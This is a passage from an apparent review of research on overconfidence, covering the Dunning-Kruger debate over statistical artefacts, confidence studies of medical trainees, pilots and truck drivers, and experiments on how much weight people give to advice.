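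If people with intermediate knowledge were especially prone to mistake ignorance for knowledge, they should have been unusually sure of their wrong answers. McIntosh and colleagues found no sign of this, but they fitted only straight lines, which would hide a peak in the middle. Their four-point ratings, like the self-ratings of financial literacy, are also on a different scale from test scores, so the results don't show at what level of knowledge overconfidence was greatest. The study is evidence against the idea that the least knowledgeable people are the most confident, but it neither confirms nor rules out the peak that Lackner and colleagues reported.

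As of late 2026 there seems to be no direct replication of that peak. A good replication would drop the "don't know" option, ask people how likely each of their answers was to be right, and use separate questions to sort them by knowledge. It would also need harder questions, because the 13 Eurobarometer items test facts that many people learn at school, and a physicist and a good secondary-school pupil might both get them all right. "Intermediate" on this scale means knowing about half of these basic facts, and the top group includes many people who are far from expert.

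### One interview per person

The surveys interviewed different people in each round, so they can't show anyone becoming more confident and then less so as they learned. Gonçalves-Sá's statement that confidence grows faster than knowledge means that people who scored higher were more confident than people who scored lower. A person who got six questions right at 50 may have known the same six answers, and been just as confident, at 20.

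Knowledge may not cause these people's confidence either. Confident people may read more about science and remember more of it, or a talkative family may make a child both better informed and readier to answer questions. Francisco and colleagues found much the same attitude curves after allowing for education, which makes schooling a less likely explanation but leaves many others. Experiments such as Atir and colleagues' GPS lessons are better evidence that teaching people a little can make them claim knowledge they don't have.

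Francisco and colleagues predict that people with intermediate knowledge will be less receptive to science than people with very little or a lot, and that simplified science communication may backfire by making people overconfident. Their data don't test either prediction. Someone who answers "don't know" to a question about lasers may just be uninterested, and won't necessarily listen to a physicist.

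The ten attitude statements also did not cover whether people consult experts or follow their advice. The closest was that scientific researchers' knowledge gives them a power that makes them dangerous. Among people who took a side, agreement with it was almost unrelated to knowledge. The fitted line fell by only 8 percentage points from the lowest knowledge score to the highest, compared with 57 points for the statement about science in daily life. People who thought researchers dangerous may still have taken the medicine their doctors prescribed.

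## Studies that find a different pattern, and the dispute over statistics

Lackner and colleagues' surveys found the greatest overconfidence among people with intermediate knowledge. The most famous research on the subject found it among those with the least, as did some later surveys on vaccines and farming. Psychologists disagree about how much of that pattern is psychological and how much is a statistical artifact.

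### Jokes, grammar and logic puzzles

Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and unaware of it* reports four studies of Cornell undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. The others tested logic or grammar. Students placed themselves on a percentile scale, where 50 meant exactly average and 99 the very top, and the researchers divided them into quarters by score. Over the four studies, the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile and placed themselves at about the 62nd.

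The top quarter underrated themselves on the grammar test, guessing they were at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th. But they judged their own answers well, thinking they had got 16.9 out of 20 right when they had got 16.4. They mistakenly assumed that other students had done nearly as well. The bottom quarter thought they had got 12.9 right but had got 9.2.

Kruger and Dunning called the bottom quarter's problem a dual burden. Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same skills as recognising one, so people who lack them make mistakes and then can't see them. Several weeks after the grammar test, the researchers asked the top and bottom quarters to mark five other students' papers. The top quarter's marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, against 0.37 for the bottom quarter's. After seeing the papers, the top quarter raised their own percentile ratings,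 but the bottom quarter didn't lower theirs.

The last study tested whether teaching people a skill also improves their judgement of how good they are at it. In it, 140 students each tried ten puzzles of one type. In one puzzle, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule (the answer is A and 4). Students in the bottom quarter thought they had solved 5.5 puzzles on average, but had solved 0.3.

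Half of the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet while the others did an unrelated task, and afterward everyone reviewed their answers. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their estimate from 5.3 puzzles to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

In this study, a little instruction nearly eliminated overconfidence, whereas in Hong and colleagues' experiment, five minutes with a sheet of symptoms increased it. The difference may be that the packet taught a complete method for one kind of puzzle, while the sheet taught a small part of medicine. The packet also worked almost as an answer key, because students were judging puzzles they had already done. The result doesn't show how confident they would have been about other kinds of logic problem.

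### When everyone gives the same answer

Critics argue that the pattern could appear even if low scorers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If students had no idea how they did and all guessed "60th percentile", low scorers would overestimate their rank and the highest scorers would underestimate theirs.

| Quarter | Average percentile | Self-rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12 | 60 | +48 |
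| Second | 38 | 60 | +22 |
| Third | 62 | 60 | −2 |
| Top | 88 | 60 | −28 |

The bottom quarter seem badly deluded and the top quarter slightly modest, though all of them know equally little about their own performance.

Two effects combine to produce this pattern. The first is *regression to the mean*. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so the lowest scorers' self-ratings are bound to be less extreme than their scores. The second is the *better-than-average effect*, people's general tendency to rate themselves above the middle. If everyone had said "50th percentile", the errors at the top and bottom would have been equal, at 38 points each.

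Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the objection about regression, replying that regression alone would make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom, whereas the top quarter's errors were smaller. But the better-than-average effect accounts for that difference. In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) repeated the research and found that the errors became symmetrical once they statistically removed either effect. They found no evidence that differences in metacognitive skill explained the errors.

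If the critics are right, the pattern should also change with the difficulty of the task. People rate themselves above average on easy abilities and below average on hard ones, a result that Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022) reproduced with 756 Americans in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*. If a quiz is so hard that everyone says "35th percentile", the bottom quarter will be wrong by only 23 points on average and the top quarter by 53. Burson and colleagues found this reversal in 2006, as McIntosh and Della Sala report in The Psychologist. On a very hard quiz, the worst performers rated themselves fairly accurately, while the best underrated themselves so much that they were the most mistaken, which a lack of skill can't explain.

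### The replies

Dunning answered these criticisms in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022). He cited a study in which Feld and colleagues sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their predicted and actual marks in a new exam. This avoids using one score both to rank people and to measure their mistakes. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. Dunning also cited a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed the test, only three realised it, and only 17 did after watching themselves on video.

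Dunning adds that the misjudgements are real whatever produces them, but this is true of only one of the two kinds of error involved. A student who is at the 12th percentile and doesn't know it is mistaken, even if everyone else is just as unaware of their own rank. But a student who usually scores at the 40th percentile, says "40th", and has a bad day on a short test is not mistaken about their ability. Sorting people by separate grades, as Feld and colleagues did, removes most of the second kind of error and keeps the first.

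Some studies separate confidence from skill more directly. McIntosh, Della Sala and colleagues had people point at dots on a touchscreen and rate their accuracy after each attempt. People who pointed less accurately were also worse at judging their attempts. The researchers then gave the less accurate people bigger dots and the more accurate people smaller ones, so that everybody hit about half. The less accurate people no longer overestimated their performance more than the others did, but they were still worse at judging each attempt. In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues later tested people on reasoning puzzles. Poor performers had less information for judging their answers, but they used it as efficiently as good performers used theirs.

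Nuhfer and colleagues (2017) tested more than a thousand people in science faculties, from new undergraduates to professors, and had them assess their own skills in detail. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, these self-assessments were generally accurate. The professors' errors were smaller, but the less skilled were not systematically overconfident. One critic writes in Scientific American that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well and about one in six greatly overestimated it. Dunning objects that Nuhfer's group sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident, which threw away much of the detail they had collected.

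Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) reasoned that if people of low ability have less insight, their guesses about themselves should be more scattered than other people's. In a sample of 929 adults who estimated their own intelligence, the guesses were about equally scattered at every level of intelligence. But according to *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023), this is probably a result of how the researchers recoded people's answers.

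### Fitting both explanations to 7,000 people

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, expressed the two explanations as competing mathematical models. In both, people start with an expectation of how well they will do and adjust it according to how many answers they think they got right. In the first model, everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer was right, while in the second, low scorers misjudge more often.

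The first model can produce the familiar pattern by itself. Suppose two people take a 20-question test, and each misjudges 40% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones. One gets four right, counts 2.4 of those and 6.4 of the 16 wrong answers as right, and so estimates a score of 8.8. The other gets 16 right, counts 9.6 of those and 1.6 of the four wrong answers as right, and estimates 11.2. The weaker person overestimates by 4.8 and the stronger underestimates by 4.8, before either takes any earlier expectation into account.

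Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar study with 3,515 people and a logic study with 3,543. Samples this large include enough very high and very low scorers to distinguish the two models, which isn't possible using only the average for each quarter of the participants. The second model fitted better in both studies. In that model, the error rate for grammar fell from 45% for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. For logic, it fell from 50%, which is chance level, to 35%.

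The statistical evidence for the second model was strong, but the model reduced the total squared error of the predictions by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. Low scorers probably judge their answers somewhat less accurately than others do, as Kruger and Dunning said, but most of the pattern appears without that assumption.

### Whether regression can produce a peak in the middle

On the Cornell grammar test, the bottom quarter were at the 10th percentile but guessed they were at the 61st, while the top quarter were at the 89th and guessed the 70th. The top quarter ranked 79 percentile points higher than the bottom quarter but rated themselves only 9 points higher, so overestimation fell with each step up in skill.

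Overestimation peaks in the middle only if self-ratings rise faster than scores at the bottom of the scale and more slowly further up. Regression to the mean makes self-ratings rise more slowly throughout, so it can't create a peak in a sample where most people are near the average. It can even hide one. Suppose beginners are 30% sure and get 25% right, while intermediates are 75% sure and usually get 50% right. Beginners are overconfident by 5 points and intermediates by 25. Suppose also that half of the people who score 25% on a short test are intermediates who had a bad day. Average confidence in that group is 52.5%, so they look overconfident by 27.5 points, and the bottom of the scale seems worse than the middle.

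Samples made up of two separate groups are an exception. Suppose novices normally score 30%, professionals normally score 70%, and everyone knows their usual score. Someone who scores 45% is probably a lucky novice who expected 30%, and someone who scores 55% is probably an unlucky professional who expected 70%. Measured overconfidence therefore jumps from −15 to +15 points in the middle of the scale, although nobody has misjudged their ability. Researchers who compare students with specialists and have few people in between need to rule out this effect.

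The peak that Lackner and colleagues reported is therefore unlikely to be the same artefact. The main statistical weakness of their result is guessing, which affects their measure differently.

### People who oppose the scientific consensus

In *Knowing less but presuming more*, Motta, Callaghan and Sylvester (2018) surveyed 1,310 American adults about the causes of autism. Of these, 36% thought they knew at least as much as doctors, and 34% said the same about scientists. This belief was most common among people who knew least about the causes of autism and among those who accepted more misinformation about it. People who held it were more likely to oppose mandatory vaccination and to want non-experts, such as celebrities, to have a role in vaccine policy.

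This is one of the few surveys to connect overconfidence with attitudes to expert advice. But saying "I know as much as doctors" can express a low opinion of doctors as well as a high opinion of oneself. Someone who already believes that doctors are wrong about vaccines would give this answer because of that belief, and the survey can't show whether the belief or the overconfidence came first.

Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed genetically modified foods and how well they understood them, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions on science. The more strongly people opposed the foods, the lower they scored and the better they thought they understood them. The pattern was the same for gene therapy. Results for climate change pointed the same way but were not statistically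 significant, which the researchers attribute to politics having more influence on that issue.

The most extreme opponents were the least knowledgeable group on average, but many of them may have had intermediate scores. Each question was worth between −3 and +3 points, depending on how sure people were, so total scores could run from −45 to +45. On the fitted line, the most extreme opponents scored about 8 points below people with no opposition. Changing a single answer from "definitely" right to "definitely" wrong lowers the score by 6 points.

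Fernbach's group also sorted people by opinion, but testing the claim about partial knowledge requires sorting them by knowledge. Someone who has never thought about genetically modified food may know very little about it and oppose it only mildly. The least informed people could therefore be modest about their knowledge even if the strongest opponents are not.

*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) extended the finding to seven issues on which scientists largely agree, and to Covid-19 vaccines, masks and social distancing. Across five studies, the people most opposed to the consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most. Light suggests in Portland State University's *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, new PSU study finds* that overconfidence may hinder learning, which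 could explain why teaching people the facts has not worked very well. The data would also fit the opposite order, in which people first take a side and then come to feel well informed about it.

### German adults on farming

Gabriel and Bitsch (2026), in *Do opinion leaders know more?*, had 2,022 German adults judge nine statements about farming as true or false and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. They sorted participants by knowledge. On average, participants were right 64% of the time and 70% confident, so they were overconfident by 6 percentage points. The correlation between knowledge and overconfidence was −0.78, which looks like strong evidence that the least informed people are the most overconfident.

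Most of that correlation comes from arithmetic, because overconfidence here is the bias index, and a low score automatically raises it. Judging from how widely scores and confidence varied, the correlation would have been between about −0.75 and −0.8 even if confidence had been unrelated to knowledge. The two were in fact almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. The German results therefore look much like the example in which everyone says "60th percentile", except that everyone here was about 70% sure.

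Luck makes the bottom of this scale look even worse. A person who guesses all nine answers has about a 9% chance of getting two or fewer right. Someone who guesses, gets two right and honestly reports 50% confidence each time will appear overconfident by 28 points.

Gabriel and Bitsch also plotted confidence against knowledge and found a small peak among people who got 44% right, which they compare to the early part of the popular "Mount Stupid" curve. But 44% is four answers out of nine, roughly what guessing produces, and average confidence stayed between 66% and 74% at every level of knowledge. Overconfidence was also higher among people who got two answers right (at least 44 percentage points) than among those who got four (at most 30).

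The survey also compared people by how strongly they saw themselves as sources of information on food and farming for their friends. The top fifth were 77% sure of their answers and the bottom fifth 64%, but the two groups were right equally often. Someone who asks a confident friend about farming may therefore get no better information than someone who asks a hesitant one.

### Hard and easy questions

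Overconfidence depends on the questions as well as on the people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed in 1977 that people are more miscalibrated on difficult tasks than on easy ones. People are usually overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard–easy effect*. Kruger and Dunning saw their own result as another case of the same effect, since a task can be hard because of its nature or because the person is unskilled.

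The German survey shows the effect clearly. On the three statements that people found hardest, confidence exceeded accuracy by 16 to 26 points. On the three easiest, confidence ranged from 2 points above accuracy to 7 points below it. Part of this pattern is regression again, because confidence varied much less than accuracy across statements. All three hard statements were also false, and people tend to accept what they read, so these statements were misleading as well as difficult.

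On Moore and Healy's account, overestimation can fall from beginner to expert on a shared test simply because the test is harder for beginners. Matching difficulty, as McIntosh's group did by adjusting the size of the dots, would remove this effect. Each group would get questions that it answers correctly 60% of the time.

### Experts who are sure when they are wrong

Han and Dunning (2024) found that experts were on average less overconfident than non-experts. They also looked at right and wrong answers separately. Experts were more confident than non-experts when they were right, but they were also at least as confident as non-experts when they were wrong.

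An invented example shows that these findings are compatible. An expert is right on 90% of questions, and is 95% sure when right and 80% sure when wrong. The expert's average confidence is 93.5%, so the expert is overconfident by 3.5 points. A non-expert is right on 55% of questions, and is 70% sure when right and 65% sure when wrong. The non-expert's average confidence is about 68%, so the non-expert is overconfident by about 13 points. But when wrong, the expert is 15 points more confident than the non-expert.

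An expert who asks for advice only when less than 75% sure won't ask on the one question in ten where they need help if they feel at least 75% sure of that answer too. Comparing only experts and non-experts also can't show a peak between the two groups, and the "non-experts" may include people with intermediate knowledge.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the range of people tested. If overconfidence were 5 points for beginners, 25 for intermediates and 5 for experts, a researcher who tested only intermediates and experts would see it fall from 25 to 5 and conclude that the least skilled are the most overconfident. This could be what happened at Cornell, where the students Kruger and Dunning tested all had years of experience with English and reasoning. Kruger and Dunning themselves say that people need some minimum of knowledge or experience before they overestimate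 themselves. Hardly anyone thinks they can translate Slovenian proverbs, for example, and people who have no idea how to begin a task tend to rate themselves below their peers.

That minimum depends on the kind of question. Dunning describes asking people how much £100 grows to in 20 years at 5% interest, compounded yearly. The answer is £265, but many people confidently say £200 because they add £5 a year and forget that interest also earns interest. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to make this mistake, so overconfidence can appear near the bottom of the scale. A person needs to have heard of some illnesses before misdiagnosing a rare one with equal confidence, so overconfidence there would peak higher on the scale.

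Range can't explain why the German survey and the Eurobarometer surveys differ, since both asked ordinary adults about true-or-false statements. The difference in measures probably matters most. Eurobarometer respondents could say "don't know", and those who knew least often did, so they made few mistakes. The Germans had to choose an answer, and they gave 31% of their answers with 50% confidence, meaning they were guessing. Wrong guesses lowered their scores and so raised their measured overconfidence. If the people who guessed could have said "don't know", many would have, and on Lackner and colleagues' measure they would have looked less overconfident than people who knew a little more.

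## Trainees, pilots and drivers compared by experience

Few people in the general surveys were experts on anything the questions covered. Professions have experts and sort everyone else by stage of training, so researchers can give students, trainees and qualified practitioners the same task. For pilots and truck drivers, researchers have accident and mileage records as well as answers to questions, so they can also see what people did at work.

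### Doctors deciding whether to ask for help

For a 2005 paper in the Journal of General Internal Medicine, Charles Friedman and colleagues gave difficult cases to 72 senior medical students, 72 third-year residents (doctors still training as specialists) and 72 faculty doctors who had finished training at least two years earlier. Each person diagnosed 9 of 36 cases. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist (*You think the diagnosis is correct*, 2005) that the case summaries often left out results, such as a biopsy, that would have led straight to the answer.

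After each diagnosis, participants rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to seek help with the case. Friedman's group used this rating to measure confidence, so doctors counted as confident if they said they were unlikely to seek help. The study therefore bears more directly on the claim about advice than almost any other comparison of career stages, but the researchers assumed that confident doctors seek less help and didn't test this.

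They then checked how often confidence matched correctness, meaning that people were right and wouldn't ask, or were wrong and would. It matched in 78% of the students' cases, 63% of the residents' and 64% of the faculty's. The students' figure flatters them. They were right in only about 26% of cases and confident in about 15%, so the two would have matched 67% of the time by luck. A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this:

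kappa = (observed match − match expected by luck) / (1 − match expected by luck)

Kappa is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.349 for students, 0.285 for faculty and 0.227 for residents. Residents, who have more experience than students but less than faculty, were therefore the worst at telling when they needed help.

Friedman and colleagues also reported that residents were overconfident in 41% of cases, faculty in 36% and students in 25%. These are percentages of the mismatched cases only, and students had far fewer of those. Multiplying the published figures together gives percentages of all cases:

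| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Wrong, but wouldn't ask (overconfident) | 6% | 15% | 13% |
| Right, but would ask (underconfident) | 16% | 22% | 23% |
| Wouldn't ask, as a share of wrong diagnoses | 7% | 27% | 26% |

Residents and faculty were much more often overconfident than students, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. But the 2-point gap between residents and faculty could be chance. Each group diagnosed 648 cases, and two equally overconfident groups of that size would differ by at least that much about one time in four. The true probability is higher, because the nine answers from one doctor tend to resemble each other. The difference in kappa between residents and faculty is about as uncertain. So the study shows overconfidence rising after medical school and then staying roughly level, with at most weak evidence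 of a peak among residents.

In every group, underconfidence was more common than overconfidence, partly because of how Friedman's team defined it. A doctor who is 70% sure of a correct diagnosis but would still like a colleague's opinion counts as underconfident, though asking may be sensible when the biopsy result is missing. Friedman warned that such requests can do harm, because the advice may lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. Participants were also rating what they would do in written cases, where asking took up nobody's time and caused no embarrassment.

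### Students and skin photographs

Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, found nearly the reverse. They showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to 14 medical students, 31 dermatology residents and 24 certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants picked one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% (a guess) to 100%, and chose whether to do nothing, order tests, ask for a second opinion or start treatment. On average, students were overconfident by 14.8 points, residents by 5.5 and certified dermatologists by 6.3.

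Because there were only 14 students, their true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 10 and 20 points, which is still above the other two groups. The difference between residents and specialists is negligible. Residents also diagnosed the photographs about as accurately as specialists, perhaps because nobody had the patient's history or the magnified images that dermatologists normally use. Residents therefore hardly count as an intermediate group on this task.

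Much of the conflict with Friedman's results comes from the studies' different confidence scales. A student might be 55% sure of every diagnosis, be right 40% of the time, and ask for help whenever they are less than 60% sure. Helm and colleagues would find this student overconfident by 15 points. Friedman's group would never find the student overconfident, because the student always asks for help, and would count them as underconfident in the 40% of cases they got right.

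The format of the questions matters too. Friedman's students had to come up with a diagnosis themselves, and failing to think of one is a clear sign that one needs help. Helm's students saw three diagnoses, one of which probably looked familiar, and Sieck and colleagues' account of option fixation suggests that people then build a case for the familiar one. Helm's students also knew less, since some were in their first year and none had taken a formal dermatology course, whereas Friedman's were close to graduating. Neither study included people with no medical training, so even the least experienced students had partial knowledge.

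Helm and colleagues measured how closely people's decisions to act or do nothing followed their confidence, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The figure was 0.53 for specialists, 0.24 for residents and 0.09 for students. Students often asked for a second opinion when they were sure, or failed to act when they were unsure. They were also the most overconfident group, so their weak result fits poorly with the idea that overconfidence keeps partly trained people from seeking advice. However, the measure combines second opinions with tests and treatment, so it is weak evidence about advice alone.

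Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Across all three groups, people missed the cancer and also recommended doing nothing 12% of the time.

### Sure of the wrong answer

Other recent medical studies also disagree about the stage at which people are most overconfident, but several give examples of confident mistakes by people with some training.

Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, recruited 898 French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians. Most of them judged 12 claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values (a p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect). People who got three claims right were 32.5 points surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, on a 100-point scale. Among people who got eight right, the difference was 14.2 points, because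 confidence in wrong answers rose with the score. McIntosh and colleagues found the opposite in their survey on vaccines and viruses. One possible reason is that the p-value claims included well-known misconceptions, which a person may need some training to find convincing.

Lakhlifi's group also asked how likely it was that a patient with a positive Covid-19 test was infected. Suppose that 40 people in 10,000 are infected. A test that detects 90% of infected people and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people gives 36 true positives and about 100 false ones. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 36 in 136 chance of being infected, or 26%. Only 15% of the 681 people who tried the problem came close to this, yet their median confidence was 80 out of 100. More than a third answered about 90%, confusing the share of infected people who test positive with the share of positive people who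 are infected. In one version of the question the figure of 90% didn't appear, and 36% of people still arrived at it, presumably because they knew enough to do a calculation but divided 36 by 40 instead of 136. People with more advanced training in statistics did no better.

Half-remembered anatomy may have caused a similar error in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (Ali, Zahra and colleagues, 2025). One of the seven cases was a patient with one side of the face paralysed. The working muscles pull the mouth towards the healthy side, so the side that looks distorted can be the healthy one. Many participants recognised the paralysis, but some chose the wrong side. Only 35% got the case right, though average confidence was 6.3 out of 10, barely lower than on the other cases. Overall, confidence predicted accuracy only modestly. One extra point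 on the scale went with a rise in the chance of being right from, say, 60% to 65%. The study compared only students with qualified dentists, so it couldn't have found a peak in between.

Trainees can also be too cautious. Yanatma and Kaya (2026), in *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, tested 206 Turkish anaesthesiology residents on the rules for declaring a patient brain-dead. Residents answered 81% of questions correctly but marked only 64% of their answers "confident", so they were underconfident by 17 points. As in Friedman's study, a yes-or-no measure exaggerates underconfidence, since a resident who is 75% sure may well tick "not confident". Half of the residents still marked at least one wrong answer "confident". Only 18% felt prepared to serve on a board that makes these decisions. Those who had attended more cases or had formal teaching felt more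 prepared, but those who scored higher on the test did not.

### The "killing zone"

The best-known claim that people with moderate experience are in most danger comes from flying. In *The Killing Zone* (2001), the flight instructor Paul Craig reported that fatal accidents among American private pilots were most frequent between about 50 and 350 hours of flying time. He attributed this to pilots feeling they have mastered the aircraft when they have little experience of rare emergencies. A third edition, based on 40 years of accident data, keeps the same range, according to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026).

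Craig counted accidents without allowing for how many pilots there were at each level of experience. Many people learn to fly and then stop, so there are far more pilots with 200 hours than with 2,000. William Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, also modelled counts at first, and showed in *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012) that smooth curves could fit accident records from 1983 to 2011. In *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2015), he then examined whether the hump was real. The number of accidents at each level of experience had a correlation of 0.845 with the number of accident-free pilots at that level, so about 71% of the variation in accident counts could simply reflect how many pilots there were.

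Knecht next calculated accident rates per pilot, using 1,868 serious or fatal accidents among 67,687 pilots between 2003 and 2007. The hump remained but shifted. For pilots without an instrument rating (the qualification for flying in cloud), the published formula gives a yearly accident rate that rises from about 0.3% at 100 hours to 0.7% at 250, peaks at just under 1% at about 500, and falls to 0.4% at 2,000. For pilots with the rating, the peak comes at about 830 hours. Both peaks are above Craig's range, and Knecht concludes that risk may stay high well past 2,000 hours.

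Even the peaks are uncertain. Knecht considers the predictions fairly reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without the rating and 500 for those with it, because there are too few pilots with more hours than that. The data are therefore much better evidence that risk rises after pilots qualify than that it starts to fall at any particular point.

A rate per pilot also ignores how much each pilot flies. In Knecht's data, similar shares of pilots with and without an instrument rating had an accident (2.9% and 2.6%), but those with the rating flew about 275 hours a year each and those without it about 67. Per hour flown, pilots without the rating had 3.7 times as many accidents. If pilots with 500 hours of experience fly more each year than pilots with 100, the yearly rate per pilot could rise between those points even if every hour were equally safe. Researchers can't easily correct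 for this because the official estimates of flying hours have weaknesses that, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), rule out a confident assessment of safety in private flying.

The fall in risk at the upper end needn't mean that anyone improved. Suppose half of new pilots are careful, with a yearly accident risk of 0.5%, and half are careless, with a risk of 1.5%. If the careless ones all stop flying before 2,000 hours because they crash, get scared or lose interest, the average risk falls from 1% to 0.5%.

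As pilots gain experience, they also buy faster aircraft, fly further and carry passengers. The type of flying greatly affects the risk of a fatal accident. GAO found that home-built and other experimental aircraft accounted for 4% of estimated flying hours but 21% of fatal accidents, while corporate flights accounted for 14% of the hours and about 1% of the fatal accidents.

The biggest change comes when pilots get their licence and no longer need an instructor's supervision. Knecht left student pilots out, so the curve starts at about this point. A new pilot may be in more danger because of overconfidence, as Craig thinks, or because they have lost the instructor who corrected their mistakes, even if they never refused advice. Accident records don't measure confidence, so they can't separate these explanations.

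### Truck drivers forecasting their own mileage

Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, measured the confidence of 895 newly trained long-distance drivers at an American trucking company. Every Tuesday or so, for up to two years, the drivers received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to cover in the next pay week. Their pay depended on their mileage, and the researchers had company records of their actual paid miles.

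New drivers overestimated their weekly mileage by about 500 miles, roughly a quarter of what they actually drove. After 100 weeks they still overestimated it by 150 to 200 miles. Drivers fell short of their forecasts in 65% of weeks and exceeded them in the rest. Weather, traffic and slow unloading make weekly mileage vary a great deal, so a driver can blame a bad week on bad luck. Hoffman and Burks estimate that drivers learned from their results much more slowly than they would have by following Bayes' rule.

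These drivers' overconfidence was largest at the start of Hoffman and Burks's comparison and shrank slowly with experience. Park cites them as an example of confidence that rises and then falls with experience while true mileage keeps rising. The decline could be the second half of a beginner's bubble, but the comparison begins in the sixth week, after a training course of two or three weeks, so it would have missed any jump in confidence during the course or the first few trips.

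Drivers who left the company dropped out of the data, which could distort the trend in either direction. A driver who expected 100 more miles a week than another was about 6% less likely to quit, so optimists were more likely to stay, which would make overconfidence look more durable than it was. Drivers with low mileage were also more likely to quit, which would raise the average mileage of those who remained and make the gap look smaller. Hoffman and Burks therefore repeated the comparison using only drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, and found a similar pattern. Nonresponse could also have skewed the results, since the average response rate was 28% and 38% of drivers never replied, but adjusting for differences between those who did and didn't reply changed little.

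The drivers might also have been reporting hopes, or what they would manage if nothing went wrong. To test this, Hoffman and Burks ran an experiment with 272 drivers at a second company and offered some of them up to $10 or $50 a week for accurate forecasts. Neither sum had a detectable effect. The estimates are imprecise, but even the largest reductions within the margin of error, 131 miles for the $10 offer and 181 for the $50 offer, are smaller than the average overprediction of 250 miles.

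Experienced store managers show this kind of optimism too. Hoffman and Burks describe research by Huffman, Raymond and Shvets on managers who competed on quarterly results. Managers with two or more years in the job still overpredicted their ranking, and those who had done badly in an earlier contest tended to remember doing better than they had.

In one part of the experiment at the second trucking company, Hoffman and Burks told drivers that truckers tend to overestimate their mileage. The drivers lowered their forecasts somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade with time.

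## Experiments on confidence and the use of advice

The trainees, pilots and drivers in those comparisons never received an expert's answer to the question they faced, so the comparisons don't show whether they would have used it. In laboratory experiments, people do receive advice, and researchers know how accurate both the person and the adviser are. Researchers can also change how confident people feel without changing what they know.

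### A date, a second opinion and a revised date

Most of these experiments use the *judge–adviser* design, in which one person (the judge) answers a question and then sees someone else's answer (the adviser's). Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People’s Advice*, ran it with 30 students in three steps:

1. The student estimates the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal.
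2. A computer shows each question again, with the student's own estimate beside an estimate drawn at random from 50 by other students.
3. The student gives a final estimate, and earns a small bonus if it is more accurate than average.

Suppose a student guesses that the canal opened in 1905, sees an adviser's guess of 1830 and settles on 1885. The student has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser, a weight on advice of 0.27, which was also the average in the experiment. The canal opened in 1869, so the best weight would have been 36/75, or 0.48. Yaniv worked out the best weight for every answer, and it averaged 0.44. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the judges, but 28 of the 30 judges gave them less than half the weight on average.

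Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had already described this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. According to Yaniv, their judges could tell good advice from poor but discounted both. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly, and suggest that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. A half-trained person who wrongly thinks an expert has made a mistake might therefore be slow to trust that expert again.

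Yaniv argues that people discount advice because of what they can remember. Judges can recall the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's reasons. The more they know, the more reasons they can recall, so the weight they put on advice should fall as their knowledge rises. The reasons don't have to be good, and someone who has read one introductory book may still recall many.

The students got most of the benefit of the advice even though they discounted it. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. Had they given the advice 0.17 more weight every time (the difference between 0.27 and 0.44), their error would have fallen by only another 3% to 6%.

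### The average over 17,000 people

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from judge–adviser experiments, with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 39% of the way towards the advice. An earlier review, cited in *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), had put the figure at 20% to 30%. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that experiments with low weights were missing from the published record, so the true average may be somewhat below 39%.

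The researchers' description of the adviser made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. An adviser who is only as good as the judge deserves half the weight, so someone who moves 48% of the way towards a real expert's advice is probably still giving it too little weight.

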